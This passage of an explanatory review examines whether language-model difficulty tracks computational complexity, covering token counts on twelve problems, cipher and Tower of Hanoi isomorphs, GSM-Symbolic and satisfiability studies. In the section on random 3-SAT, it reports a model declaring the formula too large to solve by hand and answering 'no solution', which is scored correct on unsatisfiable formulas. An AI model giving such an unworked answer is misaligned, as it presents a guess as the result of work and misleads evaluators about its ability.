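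The token budget probably caused part of this. Base-7 multiplication took 7,391 tokens on average, and the averages for some conditions reached the limit, which suggests that every attempt in those conditions ran out of tokens. One 7-billion-parameter model failed to solve 6% of 3-digit problems and 74% of 4-digit ones. Without a test at a larger budget, we can't tell how much of this apparent collapse the limit caused.

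Familiarity probably mattered as well. Multiplying two numbers of the same length takes as many one-digit products in base 7 as in base 10, but base-7 multiplication had the most unsolved problems of the four combinations of base and operation. The models have surely seen much less base-7 arithmetic. They may also convert the numbers to base 10 and back, which takes extra tokens.

The problem size at which a model's accuracy collapses also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 14% of 6-digit base-7 multiplications on its first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If every attempt at every problem had a 14% chance of success, the model would have left less than 1% of the problems unsolved (0.86^32), not 16%. So some 6-digit problems were probably much harder for this model than others.

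### Token counts for twelve problems

The number of tokens a model writes when it works through a problem in steps might measure how hard the problem is. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this number follows worst-case complexity. They generated 32 instances of each of 12 classic computer science problems at every size from 10 to 100, in steps of 10. Five open models solved them without tools: two from Nvidia's Nemotron family, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

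For each model, Wu and colleagues ranked the problems by average token count and by worst-case running time. The rank correlations were between 0.008 and 0.213, so the two rankings were at most weakly related. The table shows seven of the problems, with token counts averaged over all sizes and models. The running times are for the best standard methods.

| Problem | Task | Worst-case time | Average tokens |
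|---|---|---|---|
| Four sum | Find four numbers that add up to a target | n³ | 1,968 |
| Subset sum | Find any set of numbers that adds up to a target | 2^n | 3,508 |
| Maximum subarray | Find the largest sum of neighboring numbers | n | 4,411 |
| Sorting | Put the numbers in order | n log n | 5,466 |
| Longest common subsequence | Find the longest sequence of letters shared by two strings | n² | 10,505 |
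| Four sum closest | Find the four numbers whose sum is closest to a target | n³ | 10,926 |
| Knapsack | Choose the most valuable items within a weight limit | n × weight limit | 12,421 |

Sorting took about 56% more tokens than subset sum, even though sorting has fast algorithms and subset sum is NP-hard. One Nemotron model also needed a larger token budget for sorting than for subset sum to solve half of the 80-number instances. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting takes more tokens because the model has to write out a long, ordered answer and mistakes carry over, while it can often solve subset sum by looking at a few numbers at a time.

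They then proposed a measure of their own, which they call LLM Complexity. They let a model write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, cut the text off at different lengths from 1,000 tokens up, and asked for an answer based on each shortened version. This gives a curve of accuracy against token budget, with the budget on a logarithmic scale. LLM Complexity is one minus the area under the curve, divided by the width of the scale so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

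LLM Complexity = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve) / (log 16,000 − log 1,000).

Three hypothetical tasks show how it works.

| Task | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | LLM Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Each doubling of the budget has the same width on the logarithmic scale. For task A, accuracy averages 25%, 75%, 100% and 100% over the four doublings, so the overall average is 75% and the complexity is 0.25. Task B needs twice as many tokens and scores 0.50. Task C also scores 0.50, but the model gets it right half the time whatever its budget. The measure therefore can't distinguish a task that needs more tokens from one where extra tokens don't help.

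Wu and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at a token limit without giving it the limit in advance. If the prompt stated a limit of 2,000 tokens, the model might use a shorter method, so the measure may overstate how many tokens a task requires.

### Small numbers and random lists

The low correlations are less surprising than they seem, because worst-case complexity describes a problem's hardest instances, while Wu and colleagues averaged token counts over generated instances with at most 100 elements. There are also only 12 problems, so a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with an underlying one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7.

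Subset sum is also much easier when the numbers are small. In the sample prompt that Wu and colleagues print, the model has to find numbers from the list 96, 11, 82, 59 and 54 that add up to 302, the sum of the whole list. If the longer lists also contain only numbers up to 100, a list of 100 numbers adds up to at most 10,000. A dynamic programming algorithm can then go through the list once, recording which totals it can reach so far, instead of trying all 2^100 subsets. This takes at most 100 × 10,000 = 1 million updates, which a computer does almost instantly. Wu and colleagues mention this method in a note but rank subset sum by its exponential worst case.

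A million updates would be far too many for a language model to write out, but a long list of small numbers allows an easier approach. If 100 numbers are picked at random between 1 and 100, about 10^27 different subsets add up to any given target near the middle of the range of possible sums. A solver can add numbers until it gets close to the target, then swap a few to reach it. With only 10 numbers, about four subsets reach such a target, so in this respect longer lists are easier. A list of 100 numbers would be hard only if each had around 30 digits, so that few subsets hit the target exactly.

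Sorting may be harder for a language model than its running time suggests. The n log n figure is the number of comparisons on a machine that can move numbers in memory, but a model can't change text it has already written. If it inserts the numbers one at a time and rewrites the list after each insertion, it writes n(n + 1)/2 numbers. That averages about 1,950 numbers over the ten sizes, or 3,900 to 5,900 tokens at two or three tokens per number. The measured average of 5,466 tokens falls in this range. Wu and colleagues don't report which methods the models used, so this is only a possible explanation.

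So the comparison doesn't show that models do hard computations easily. To test whether models use more tokens on instances that require more computation, researchers would have to run a solver on each instance and compare the amount of search it does with the model's token count, as they can with satisfiability problems.

### What token counts still tell us

The results show that a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to how much a model will write. For example, a model that struggles to sort 100 numbers may have had to write more than one that solved a subset sum problem.

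Four sum and four sum closest both have a worst-case time of n³, but four sum closest took more than five times as many tokens. In four sum, the solver can stop as soon as it finds four numbers that add up to the target. In four sum closest, Wu and colleagues ensure that no exact solution exists, so a solver that finds a near miss still has to rule out closer ones. Blocks World has the same distinction between finding any valid plan (satisficing planning) and finding the shortest one (optimal planning).

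Accuracy on four sum closest also did not fall steadily as the lists got longer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to heuristics that narrow the search to a few candidates. The way they generated the instances may also have contributed. A list of 100 numbers has 3.9 million groups of four. If the numbers are all below 200, as in the sample prompts, these groups produce almost every possible sum. A target with no exact solution would then have to be unusual, such as one larger than the sum of the four largest numbers, in which case the solver would only have to pick those four.

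The five models largely agreed on which tasks were harder. When Wu and colleagues ranked every combination of problem and size by LLM Complexity, the rank correlation between two models averaged 0.83. Ranking by token count gave 0.84, so their measure did not improve agreement between models. But LLM Complexity rankings changed less with the prompt. When Wu and colleagues told the models not to explain their reasoning, the LLM Complexity ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the rankings from other prompts, compared with 0.76 for token count.

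Much of this shared difficulty seems to come from the length of the answers. For the four models with reported figures, LLM Complexity had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the length of the correct answer, but only 0.28 with worst-case time. Token counts therefore combine the work of finding an answer with the work of writing it down, so researchers comparing how much search two problems require from a model should choose problems with answers of similar length.

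Token-based difficulty also differs from difficulty as people usually judge it. Wu and colleagues applied their measure to 200 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had labeled for difficulty using a competition website's guidelines. The models' rankings of the problems agreed moderately with one another, but their correlations with the labels ranged from −0.11 to 0.00. The labels may be unreliable, since a language model assigned them. But a competition problem with a short solution can also be hard for a person and take a model few tokens, while a 15-digit multiplication requires no insight and can take thousands.

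## The same problem in different words

Researchers can match difficulty by changing only how the prompt describes a task, so that any drop in accuracy must come from the description. They can disguise the names, as in the planning tasks, or relabel the variables of a logic formula, such as one about fitting too many pigeons into too few holes.

The hard part is making sure that the two versions really match. New numbers, for example, may make the arithmetic harder.

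### Monsters and globes

Psychologists used this design on people long before anyone used it on language models. In 1974, John Hayes and Herbert Simon began publishing experiments on isomorphs of Tower of Hanoi, which are puzzles with the same positions and moves but a different story. The three-disk puzzle has 27 positions. In the isomorphs, three monsters of different sizes hold three globes of different sizes, and each monster has to end up with the globe that matches its size. In Monster Move, the monsters pass the globes to one another. In Monster Change, they change the sizes of the globes they hold.

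The table shows how the puzzles correspond and how long people took on average, according to Lewis (1992), in *Why are Situations Hard*.

| Puzzle | What acts as a disk | What acts as a peg | Average solution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disk | Peg | Under 2 minutes |
| Monster Move | Globe | Monster | 14 minutes |
| Monster Change | Monster | Size of globe | About 30 minutes |

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon studied a wider range of isomorphs in 1985 and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. The branching factor and the length of the shortest solution can't explain the difference, because they are the same in every version.

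Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed the differences to how much a person must hold in mind to check whether a move is legal. With real disks, a player can see that a large disk would land on a smaller one. In Monster Move, the player has to compare globes held by two different monsters, remembering one while looking at the other. In Monster Change, the player must first imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with another. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, built a computer model of this process whose working memory had room for about five items. They estimated that remembering one rule of Monster Change takes up four or five of those places at first, compared with three or four in Monster Move.

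People also solved the puzzles in two phases. They first made slow moves that left them as far from the goal as when they started, and this phase was longer in the harder versions. Once they had learned the rules well enough to plan two moves at a time, they finished in about a minute, whichever version they had. So people could solve all the versions, but an awkward description delayed their planning.

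A program that stores the 27 positions as a list does the same work on each version, but a person checking the rules does more work per move in Monster Change.

### Common and rare ciphers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar design to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so the researchers expected them to do better on common tasks and likely answers, even when a simple procedure works equally well in every case.

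One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding works the same way for every shift, but people mostly write about three of them: 1, the simplest example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, a convention on internet forums. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on each of the 22 less common shifts.

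The second result concerns the answer instead of the task. GPT-4 decoded a message correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" To make the unlikely strings, McCoy and colleagues replaced words with others of the same length in letters and tokens, then shuffled them, so the amount of text to decode was the same.

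This second comparison isn't perfectly matched, because an ordinary sentence helps the solver. A solver who has decoded most of the letters can guess the rest, and can notice a mistake when the result isn't a word. Guessing also causes errors when the answer isn't ordinary English. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but the model answered "ranker zlmqwe", replacing the first word with a real one. Guessing can't explain the gap between shifts of 1 and 2, though, because the sentences were the same for every shift.

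Reasoning models largely closed the gap between common and rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with o1-preview. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3%. For o1-preview, the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

But o1-preview still did better when the answer was likely. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, though its accuracy was almost the same on both. The acronym result resembles the one with monsters and globes, where people took longer on the unfamiliar versions but solved them.

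A model can also fail on a rare version because it doesn't write out its work. In the 2025 cipher test, GPT-4o decoded one message correctly after listing how each letter changes, but got an encoding task wrong when it answered directly. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating better instructions. The method improved results most on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions told models what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If instructions alone can raise a score, at least part of the original failure came from how the model approached the task.

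### School mathematics with new names and numbers

The most widely discussed test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), whose lead researcher later worked on *The Illusion of Thinking*. It is based on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems. Models may have seen these problems in training because they are public. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test.

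They then made harder and easier versions by adding or removing clauses, and a version called NoOp by adding a statement that doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples before every question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Version | Change in the work required | Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma2-9b-it | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
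|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original questions | None | 88.0 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| New names and numbers | Same steps, different arithmetic | 82.1 | 79.1 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| One clause removed | Fewer steps | 87.6 | 84.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| One clause added | More steps | 64.8 | 68.1 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Two clauses added | More steps | 44.8 | 41.8 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Irrelevant statement added | Same steps, but the model must judge what matters | 22.4 | 22.3 | 63.1 | 77.4 |

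Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasized how much scores varied between versions of the same test. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores on the 50 versions were more than 12 points apart. Of the 25 models, 21 also scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new ones. The researchers hypothesized that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

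The researchers also changed only the names in some tests and only the numbers in others. Changing only the names is the closest to a difficulty-matched comparison because it leaves the calculation the same. It had the smallest effect, and scores on the original questions were then much closer to the middle of the range of scores on the new ones. Changing the numbers produced the larger drops.

### Larger numbers and sampling noise

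Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, asked whether the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. They examined the one template that the Apple paper prints in full, which is about a collection of toys. In the original question, the total number of toys is 62 and the answer is 14. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original question.

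They measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition as the numbers got longer, and used the results to predict accuracy on this question. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the Apple ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is nearly as large as the model's actual drop of 5.9 points on the whole test. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predicted gap was only 0.8 points. One template can't show how much the numbers changed across all 100 templates, but it does show that a model could reason perfectly and still lose several points to arithmetic errors.

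They also argued that the variation between the 50 versions is what chance would produce. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its score varies with a standard deviation of

√(100 × p × (1 − p)) points.

For Gemma2-9b-it, which averaged 79.1%, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The measured value was only 3.0, probably because some templates are nearly always easy for a model and others nearly always hard. The formula also gives larger values as p approaches 50%, which accounts for much of the increase in variation that the Apple team found when it added clauses.

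The score on the original 100 questions is uncertain too, because a score of 87% on that many questions is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79% to 92%. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference between the original and new questions, three did worse on the new ones and one did better.

Two of those four results are doubtful. The Apple paper reports the same scores and standard deviations on the new questions for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b as for their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests a copying error. On the other hand, tests on 100 questions often miss real drops of a few points. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of an overall decline when they compared groups of models.

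Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper, accepting that their results would not be significant under these assumptions but rejecting the assumptions. They argue that a solver that truly understands a question should get every renamed version of it right, so its results shouldn't vary like coin flips. That reasonably describes a perfect solver, and they show that Gemma2-9b falls short of it. But so would a solver that understands the question and occasionally slips, so the result doesn't show whether the model understands the questions.

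Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, using a statistical method that allows each template to have its own difficulty. With the original prompt, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. They also compared the numbers in all the questions and found that the new numbers were larger overall, although the Apple paper had reported no significant increase in their range.

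To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so that each extra digit adds about one. The original toy question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, has a total of about 5.1. A typical new version, with 50, 50, 50 and 300, has a total of about 7.6. Once they accounted for this total, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. This doesn't prove that the numbers caused the whole drop for those four, since a smaller real effect could remain undetected.

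The drops in the other models seem to have different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculations, which points to weak arithmetic. Gemma2-9b and the mathematics model Mathstral showed a drop only with the original prompt, and the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

The Apple team's own check supports this for Gemma. The team extracted the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If each question took four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by only about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 7.9. So arithmetic errors probably don't explain the whole decline, and some models do seem to have done better on questions they had seen before.

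### Added clauses

The versions with extra clauses are a different kind of test because they require more work. In one example, the task is to find the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. This takes four calculations: the cost of the first 10 minutes, the number of minutes left, their cost and the total. A further price cut after 25 minutes raises the number of calculations to seven, and a discount on bills above $10 raises it to eight.

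Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, as they would expect if models weren't reasoning formally. But small errors also add up over more steps, as in Tower of Hanoi. Phi-3.5-mini scored 82.1% on the questions without extra clauses. If those took four steps each, like the phone question, its accuracy per step was about 95.2%, and the model should score 71% with seven steps and 67% with eight. It actually scored 64.8% and 44.8%, so a constant error rate explains only part of this model's fall in accuracy. The discount is also a new kind of condition for the model to interpret, and the phone question may not be typical.

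Extra clauses reduced accuracy much less for the stronger models in the study. GPT-4o lost about 7 points with two extra clauses, and o1-preview scored between 92.7% and 95.4% with none, one or two. Losing accuracy with extra clauses was therefore a weakness of particular models in 2024, and o1-preview was already an exception when the paper appeared.

### Irrelevant facts

NoOp produced the largest drops, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

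Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a reader could take the mention of small kiwis as a hint to leave them out of the count. NoOp keeps the calculation the same but also requires the reader to judge what the writer meant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. Apple had not released its NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote irrelevant statements for 1,000 questions, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then removed the statements it judged could reasonably affect the answer, which left 117. For example, it kept a statement about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors when the order was smaller, but removed one about last month's sale price.

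With all the statements included, scores dropped about as much as in the Apple study. On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. With so few questions, the test could miss a real drop of a few points, but not one of 30. Opus also checked the statements and kept three times as many, and the models still showed no significant drop.

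This is good evidence that ambiguity caused most of GPT-4o's decline. It is weaker evidence that irrelevant facts no longer mislead models, because language models chose which questions to keep and may have removed the ones that confused them. Most people would probably ignore last month's sale price. It would be fairer to have people solve the questions and keep those on which they agree.

Some of the original errors are also hard to blame on ambiguity. One question asks what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Some smaller models failed even after seeing eight worked examples that ignored an irrelevant statement, which should have made the writer's intention clear.

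### What a gap between matched versions means

When a model is less accurate on one of two versions that need the same computation, its success depends partly on how the problem is described. For example, GPT-4's 76% accuracy with a shift of 3 gave no reason to expect that it could handle a shift of 2. We would normally assume that a person who can do one can do the other.

But the gap doesn't show that the model can't do the computation. People needed about half an hour for a puzzle that took under two minutes with disks and pegs, and nobody concludes that they can't solve a 27-position puzzle. People also don't automatically recognize that two puzzles are the same. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people who had solved a Move version didn't benefit from it on their first attempt at a Change version, but did by their third.

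The psychologists mostly measured how long people took, while tests of language models mostly measure accuracy within a limited number of tokens. If an unfamiliar description makes a model use more tokens, its accuracy might hold up under a large token budget but fall under a small one. Researchers should report token use along with accuracy, and run the unfamiliar version again with a larger budget or clearer instructions. If the gap closes, the model could do the computation but needed more tokens or clearer instructions to start it.

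The lack of a gap in accuracy between common and rare versions of a task can also mislead. GPT-3.5 encoded almost nothing correctly with a shift of 13 or 2, so it had no room to do worse with 2, the rarer shift. At the other extreme, o1-preview sorted ordinary word lists about as well in reverse alphabetical order as in alphabetical order. When McCoy and colleagues gave it lists in which every word began with "i", which are harder to sort, it did substantially worse in reverse order than in alphabetical order.

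## Satisfiability problems: hard for a solver, hard for a model?

The puzzles about monsters and ciphers kept the computation the same and changed the description. Researchers can do the reverse with logic formulas, because two formulas can look alike and be about equally long while one takes a solver fifty times as much search as the other. If a model's difficulty comes from the computation an instance requires, the model should do worse on the formula that takes more search.

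### Clauses, assignments and solvers

The satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether there is a way to set some true-or-false variables so that a formula comes out true. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one part of every clause has to hold. Here is an example with three variables:

- a or b or c
- not a, or b, or not c
- a, or not b, or c
- not a, or not b, or c

Three variables have 2^3 = 8 assignments, and each clause rules out exactly one. The first clause, for example, rules out the assignment that makes all three variables false. The formula's four clauses leave four assignments, such as a false, b false and c true, so it is satisfiable. Adding the other four possible clauses would rule out the rest and make it unsatisfiable.

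3-SAT, in which every clause has three literals (variables or their negations), is NP-hard, while 2-SAT, with two per clause, can be solved quickly for every formula. A modern SAT solver sets one variable, works out which others that choice forces, and repeats this until it finds a satisfying assignment or hits a conflict. After a conflict, it adds a clause that rules out the choices that caused it, then backs up. Researchers count these conflicts to compare how hard formulas are, as they do with logic grid puzzles.

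### The threshold at 4.267 clauses per variable

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), asked why many NP-hard problems are easy in practice. They generated random route, coloring and satisfiability problems and found that the hard ones clustered around a critical level of constraint. Below that level, a problem has many solutions, so a search soon finds one. Above it, almost every path fails early, so a search soon shows that no solution exists. Near the critical level, many assignments satisfy almost all the constraints, and the search goes a long way before they fail.

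*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) found that solver effort on random 3-SAT peaks at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Later work puts the satisfiability threshold at 4.267. Nearly all very large random formulas are satisfiable below this ratio and unsatisfiable above it.

The pattern holds on average, but Gent and Walsh (1994) found rare formulas in the supposedly easy region that were harder than typical ones from the hard region. 2-SAT also has a threshold, at one clause per variable, but its formulas are easy to solve even there.

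### Ordinary models and DeepSeek-R1

In 2025, Hazra and colleagues used this threshold to test whether language models can reason. They used about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables and 1 to 11 clauses per variable. Some prompts gave the formula as lists of numbers. Others described people's likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose dishes that satisfied everyone. In the main test, the model had to produce a working assignment or report that none existed.

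GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on formulas with few or many clauses, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region in between. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy regions. It also wrote more as the formulas got longer, while the other models' answers stayed about the same length.

Hazra and colleagues concluded that ordinary models rely on statistical patterns and fail when those patterns no longer help, whereas R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. They based this partly on R1's written work, in which it tried values, followed the consequences and backtracked after contradictions. R1 also made mistakes, sometimes stopping before covering every branch and in one case checking only 47 of 48 clauses.

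The group had been more pessimistic a year earlier. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and several other models on the same kind of formulas and concluded that language models are "incapable of performing true reasoning". R1's results show that this conclusion was too broad. In the earlier tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached nearly 100% when it only had to translate the menu into a formula for a solver, which already showed that it understood the problem but could not do the search.

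R1 also had up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning before its answer, while the other models had limits of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens in total. The limits probably explain little of the gap, since the ordinary models didn't write more when the formulas got longer.

### Only 1,024 assignments

Ten variables have only 2^10 = 1,024 assignments, so a solver can handle any of these formulas almost instantly, even those in the hard region. The fall in accuracy must therefore have a cause other than a large search. One possible cause is that the chance of guessing correctly also depends on the number of clauses.

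A random clause with three variables rules out one eighth of all assignments. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark that generates new problems for each test, gives the resulting formula for the average number of satisfying assignments. For 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses it is

2^n × (7/8)^m.

The table applies this to 10 variables. The last column is the best possible chance that at least one of ten random guesses works.

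| Clauses per variable | Clauses | Average number of satisfying assignments | At least one of ten guesses works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 269 | up to 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 71 | up to 51% |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | up to 17% |
| 4.3 | 43 | 3.3 | up to 3% |
| 6 | 60 | 0.34 | up to 0.3% |
| 8 | 80 | 0.02 | about 0% |

Suppose a model tries ten random assignments and answers "no solution" if they all fail. With one clause per variable, it is nearly always right. Its accuracy falls as added clauses make solutions rare, then rises again because most formulas with many clauses have no solution. An average of 0.34 satisfying assignments means that at least 66% of formulas have none, and at eight clauses per variable at least 98% have none. This model would show an easy-hard-easy curve like the one Hazra and colleagues found, without doing any search that gets harder near the threshold.

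Some models did something close to this. Hazra and colleagues quote an answer in which a model writes that solving such a large formula by hand isn't practical and then returns the empty result that stands for "no solution", which is scored as correct when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Hazra and colleagues also compared accuracy on satisfiable formulas with the share of assignments that satisfy each one. Ordinary models did better when the share was larger, in both the easy and the hard regions, while R1 did about equally well at any share. This supports the guessing explanation for the ordinary models but doesn't prove it, because a formula with many solutions is also easier to solve by search.

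Holding the ratio of clauses to variables fixed does not control for guessing either. A random assignment satisfies a formula of m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. At the threshold, that is about 10% for 4 variables (17 clauses) and 0.3% for 10 variables (43 clauses). A test that mixes sizes at the same ratio, as both this study and *BeyondBench* do, therefore includes some instances that are about thirty times easier to guess than others.

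Hazra and colleagues also tested 2-SAT, and the ordinary models did worse near its threshold too. Those formulas had at most 10 variables, and a fast method solves every 2-SAT instance, so none of them could be hard in the sense of requiring a long search.

Researchers can separate the two factors by fixing the number of solutions. Mammen and Hogg (1997), in *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty*, did this for conventional search programs. They generated small random problems, each with 10 variables that could take three values, and kept only those with a chosen number of solutions, such as exactly one or none. The peak in search effort remained for some search methods and disappeared for others. For problems with no solution, effort rose with the size of the smallest part that was contradictory on its own. A similar test of language models would show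 whether accuracy still dips when every formula has, say, exactly three satisfying assignments.

### Parity formulas with the same density

Verma (2026) compared formulas that have nearly the same number of clauses per variable but require very different amounts of solver effort (*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*). The main test used Tseitin formulas, which describe a network of points joined by lines. Each line is a variable that can be on or off. Each point is labeled even or odd, and the number of "on" lines meeting there must match its label. Every line has two ends, so adding up the counts at all the points counts each "on" line twice and gives an even total. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if an odd number of points are labeled odd.

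A person who notices this can prove it in two sentences. SAT solvers usually can't, because they work only with the clauses and prove contradictions by resolution, which combines two clauses into a new one. Combining the rules for a group of points gives a rule about the lines that leave the group, and a rule about w lines takes 2^(w−1) clauses to write. In a ladder-shaped network, a solver can work from one end to the other, keeping track of only a few lines at a time. In an expander, where every sizable group of points has many lines leaving it, the rules soon cover so many lines that the proof becomes exponentially long.

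With 12 points, an expander formula has 18 variables and 48 clauses, and a ladder formula has 16 variables and 40 clauses. The two are close in size, but ladder formulas are somewhat shorter and some of their clauses have only two parts.

Verma ran the solver Glucose on both kinds. At about 60 variables, it needed on average 51 times as many conflicts for the expanders as for the other kind, and the expanders were also harder for five other solvers. But Verma tested the models on formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy approached a floor on larger ones. In the matched formulas, which had about 12 to 24 variables, the ratio was only about 3.5, so the main test did not include the 51-fold difference.

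Verma gave three models, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the same 243 formulas and asked whether each formula was satisfiable. The table shows the models' accuracy and, for comparison, the solver's median number of conflicts. There were 60 formulas of each kind except the pigeonhole formulas (which encode fitting pigeons into too few holes). There were only three of those.

| Formulas | Satisfiable? | Median conflicts at about 24 variables | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
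|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 3 clauses per variable | Yes | 2.5 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, 6 clauses per variable | No | 11 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Ladder | No | 33 | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Expander | No | 113 | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Pigeonhole | No | 157 (30 variables) | 100% | 33% | 100% |

If solver effort predicted accuracy, all three models should have done better on ladders than on expanders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 points and Mistral by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. The pooled difference was 1.7 points in favor of ladders (p = 0.74). Across all unsatisfiable formulas, accuracy was slightly higher on those that took Glucose more conflicts. Of the four kinds of unsatisfiable formula, the random ones were easiest for Glucose, but two of the three models did worst on them.

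The gaps for individual models are more informative than the pooled figure. With 180 answers per kind of formula, the pooled figure's 95% interval runs from about −8 to +12 points, and it averages large gaps that point in opposite directions for different models. Those opposite gaps would be surprising if solver effort were the main thing that made these formulas hard.

### Yes-or-no answers

The models only had to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so the scores partly measure which answer they tend to give. Llama 4 called every random formula satisfiable, which gave it 100% on the satisfiable ones and 0% on the unsatisfiable ones. Since all the ladder and expander formulas are unsatisfiable, accuracy on them is the share that a model calls unsatisfiable. Llama 4 called expanders unsatisfiable more often than ladders, but we can't tell whether it found contradictions or responded to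 how the formulas looked.

Testing a model on satisfiable versions of the same formulas would help show whether it is guessing. Changing one point's rule from odd to even makes a Tseitin formula satisfiable without changing the number of variables or clauses. If a model called 53% of the unsatisfiable expanders unsatisfiable, and 53% of the satisfiable ones too, it would be no better than chance at telling them apart.

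*SATBench* (2025) turns logical formulas into story puzzles. On its hard puzzles, models averaged 67.3% accuracy when the puzzle was satisfiable and 39.3% when it was unsatisfiable. *SATBench* attributes the gap to the fact that a solver needs only one assignment to show that a puzzle has a solution but has to rule out all of them to show that it has none. But if every response was either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", the models answered "satisfiable" on 67.3% of the satisfiable puzzles and 60.7% of the unsatisfiable ones. A general preference for "satisfiable" would explain most of the 28-point gap.

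### Renumbering the variables

Verma also tested whether the way a formula is written mattered, using pigeonhole formulas with 3 to 7 holes. For each size, Verma kept one formula in the standard order and made 15 copies with the variables renumbered and the clauses shuffled. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable or how long its shortest resolution proof is, so the comparison is matched for difficulty for any solver that works by resolution.

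Llama 3.3 correctly called all five standard formulas unsatisfiable but got only 6.7% of the shuffled copies right. That drop of about 93 points is more than four times its gap between ladders and expanders. Llama 4 got all five standard formulas wrong, so shuffling could not lower its score, and it also got 6.7% of the copies right.

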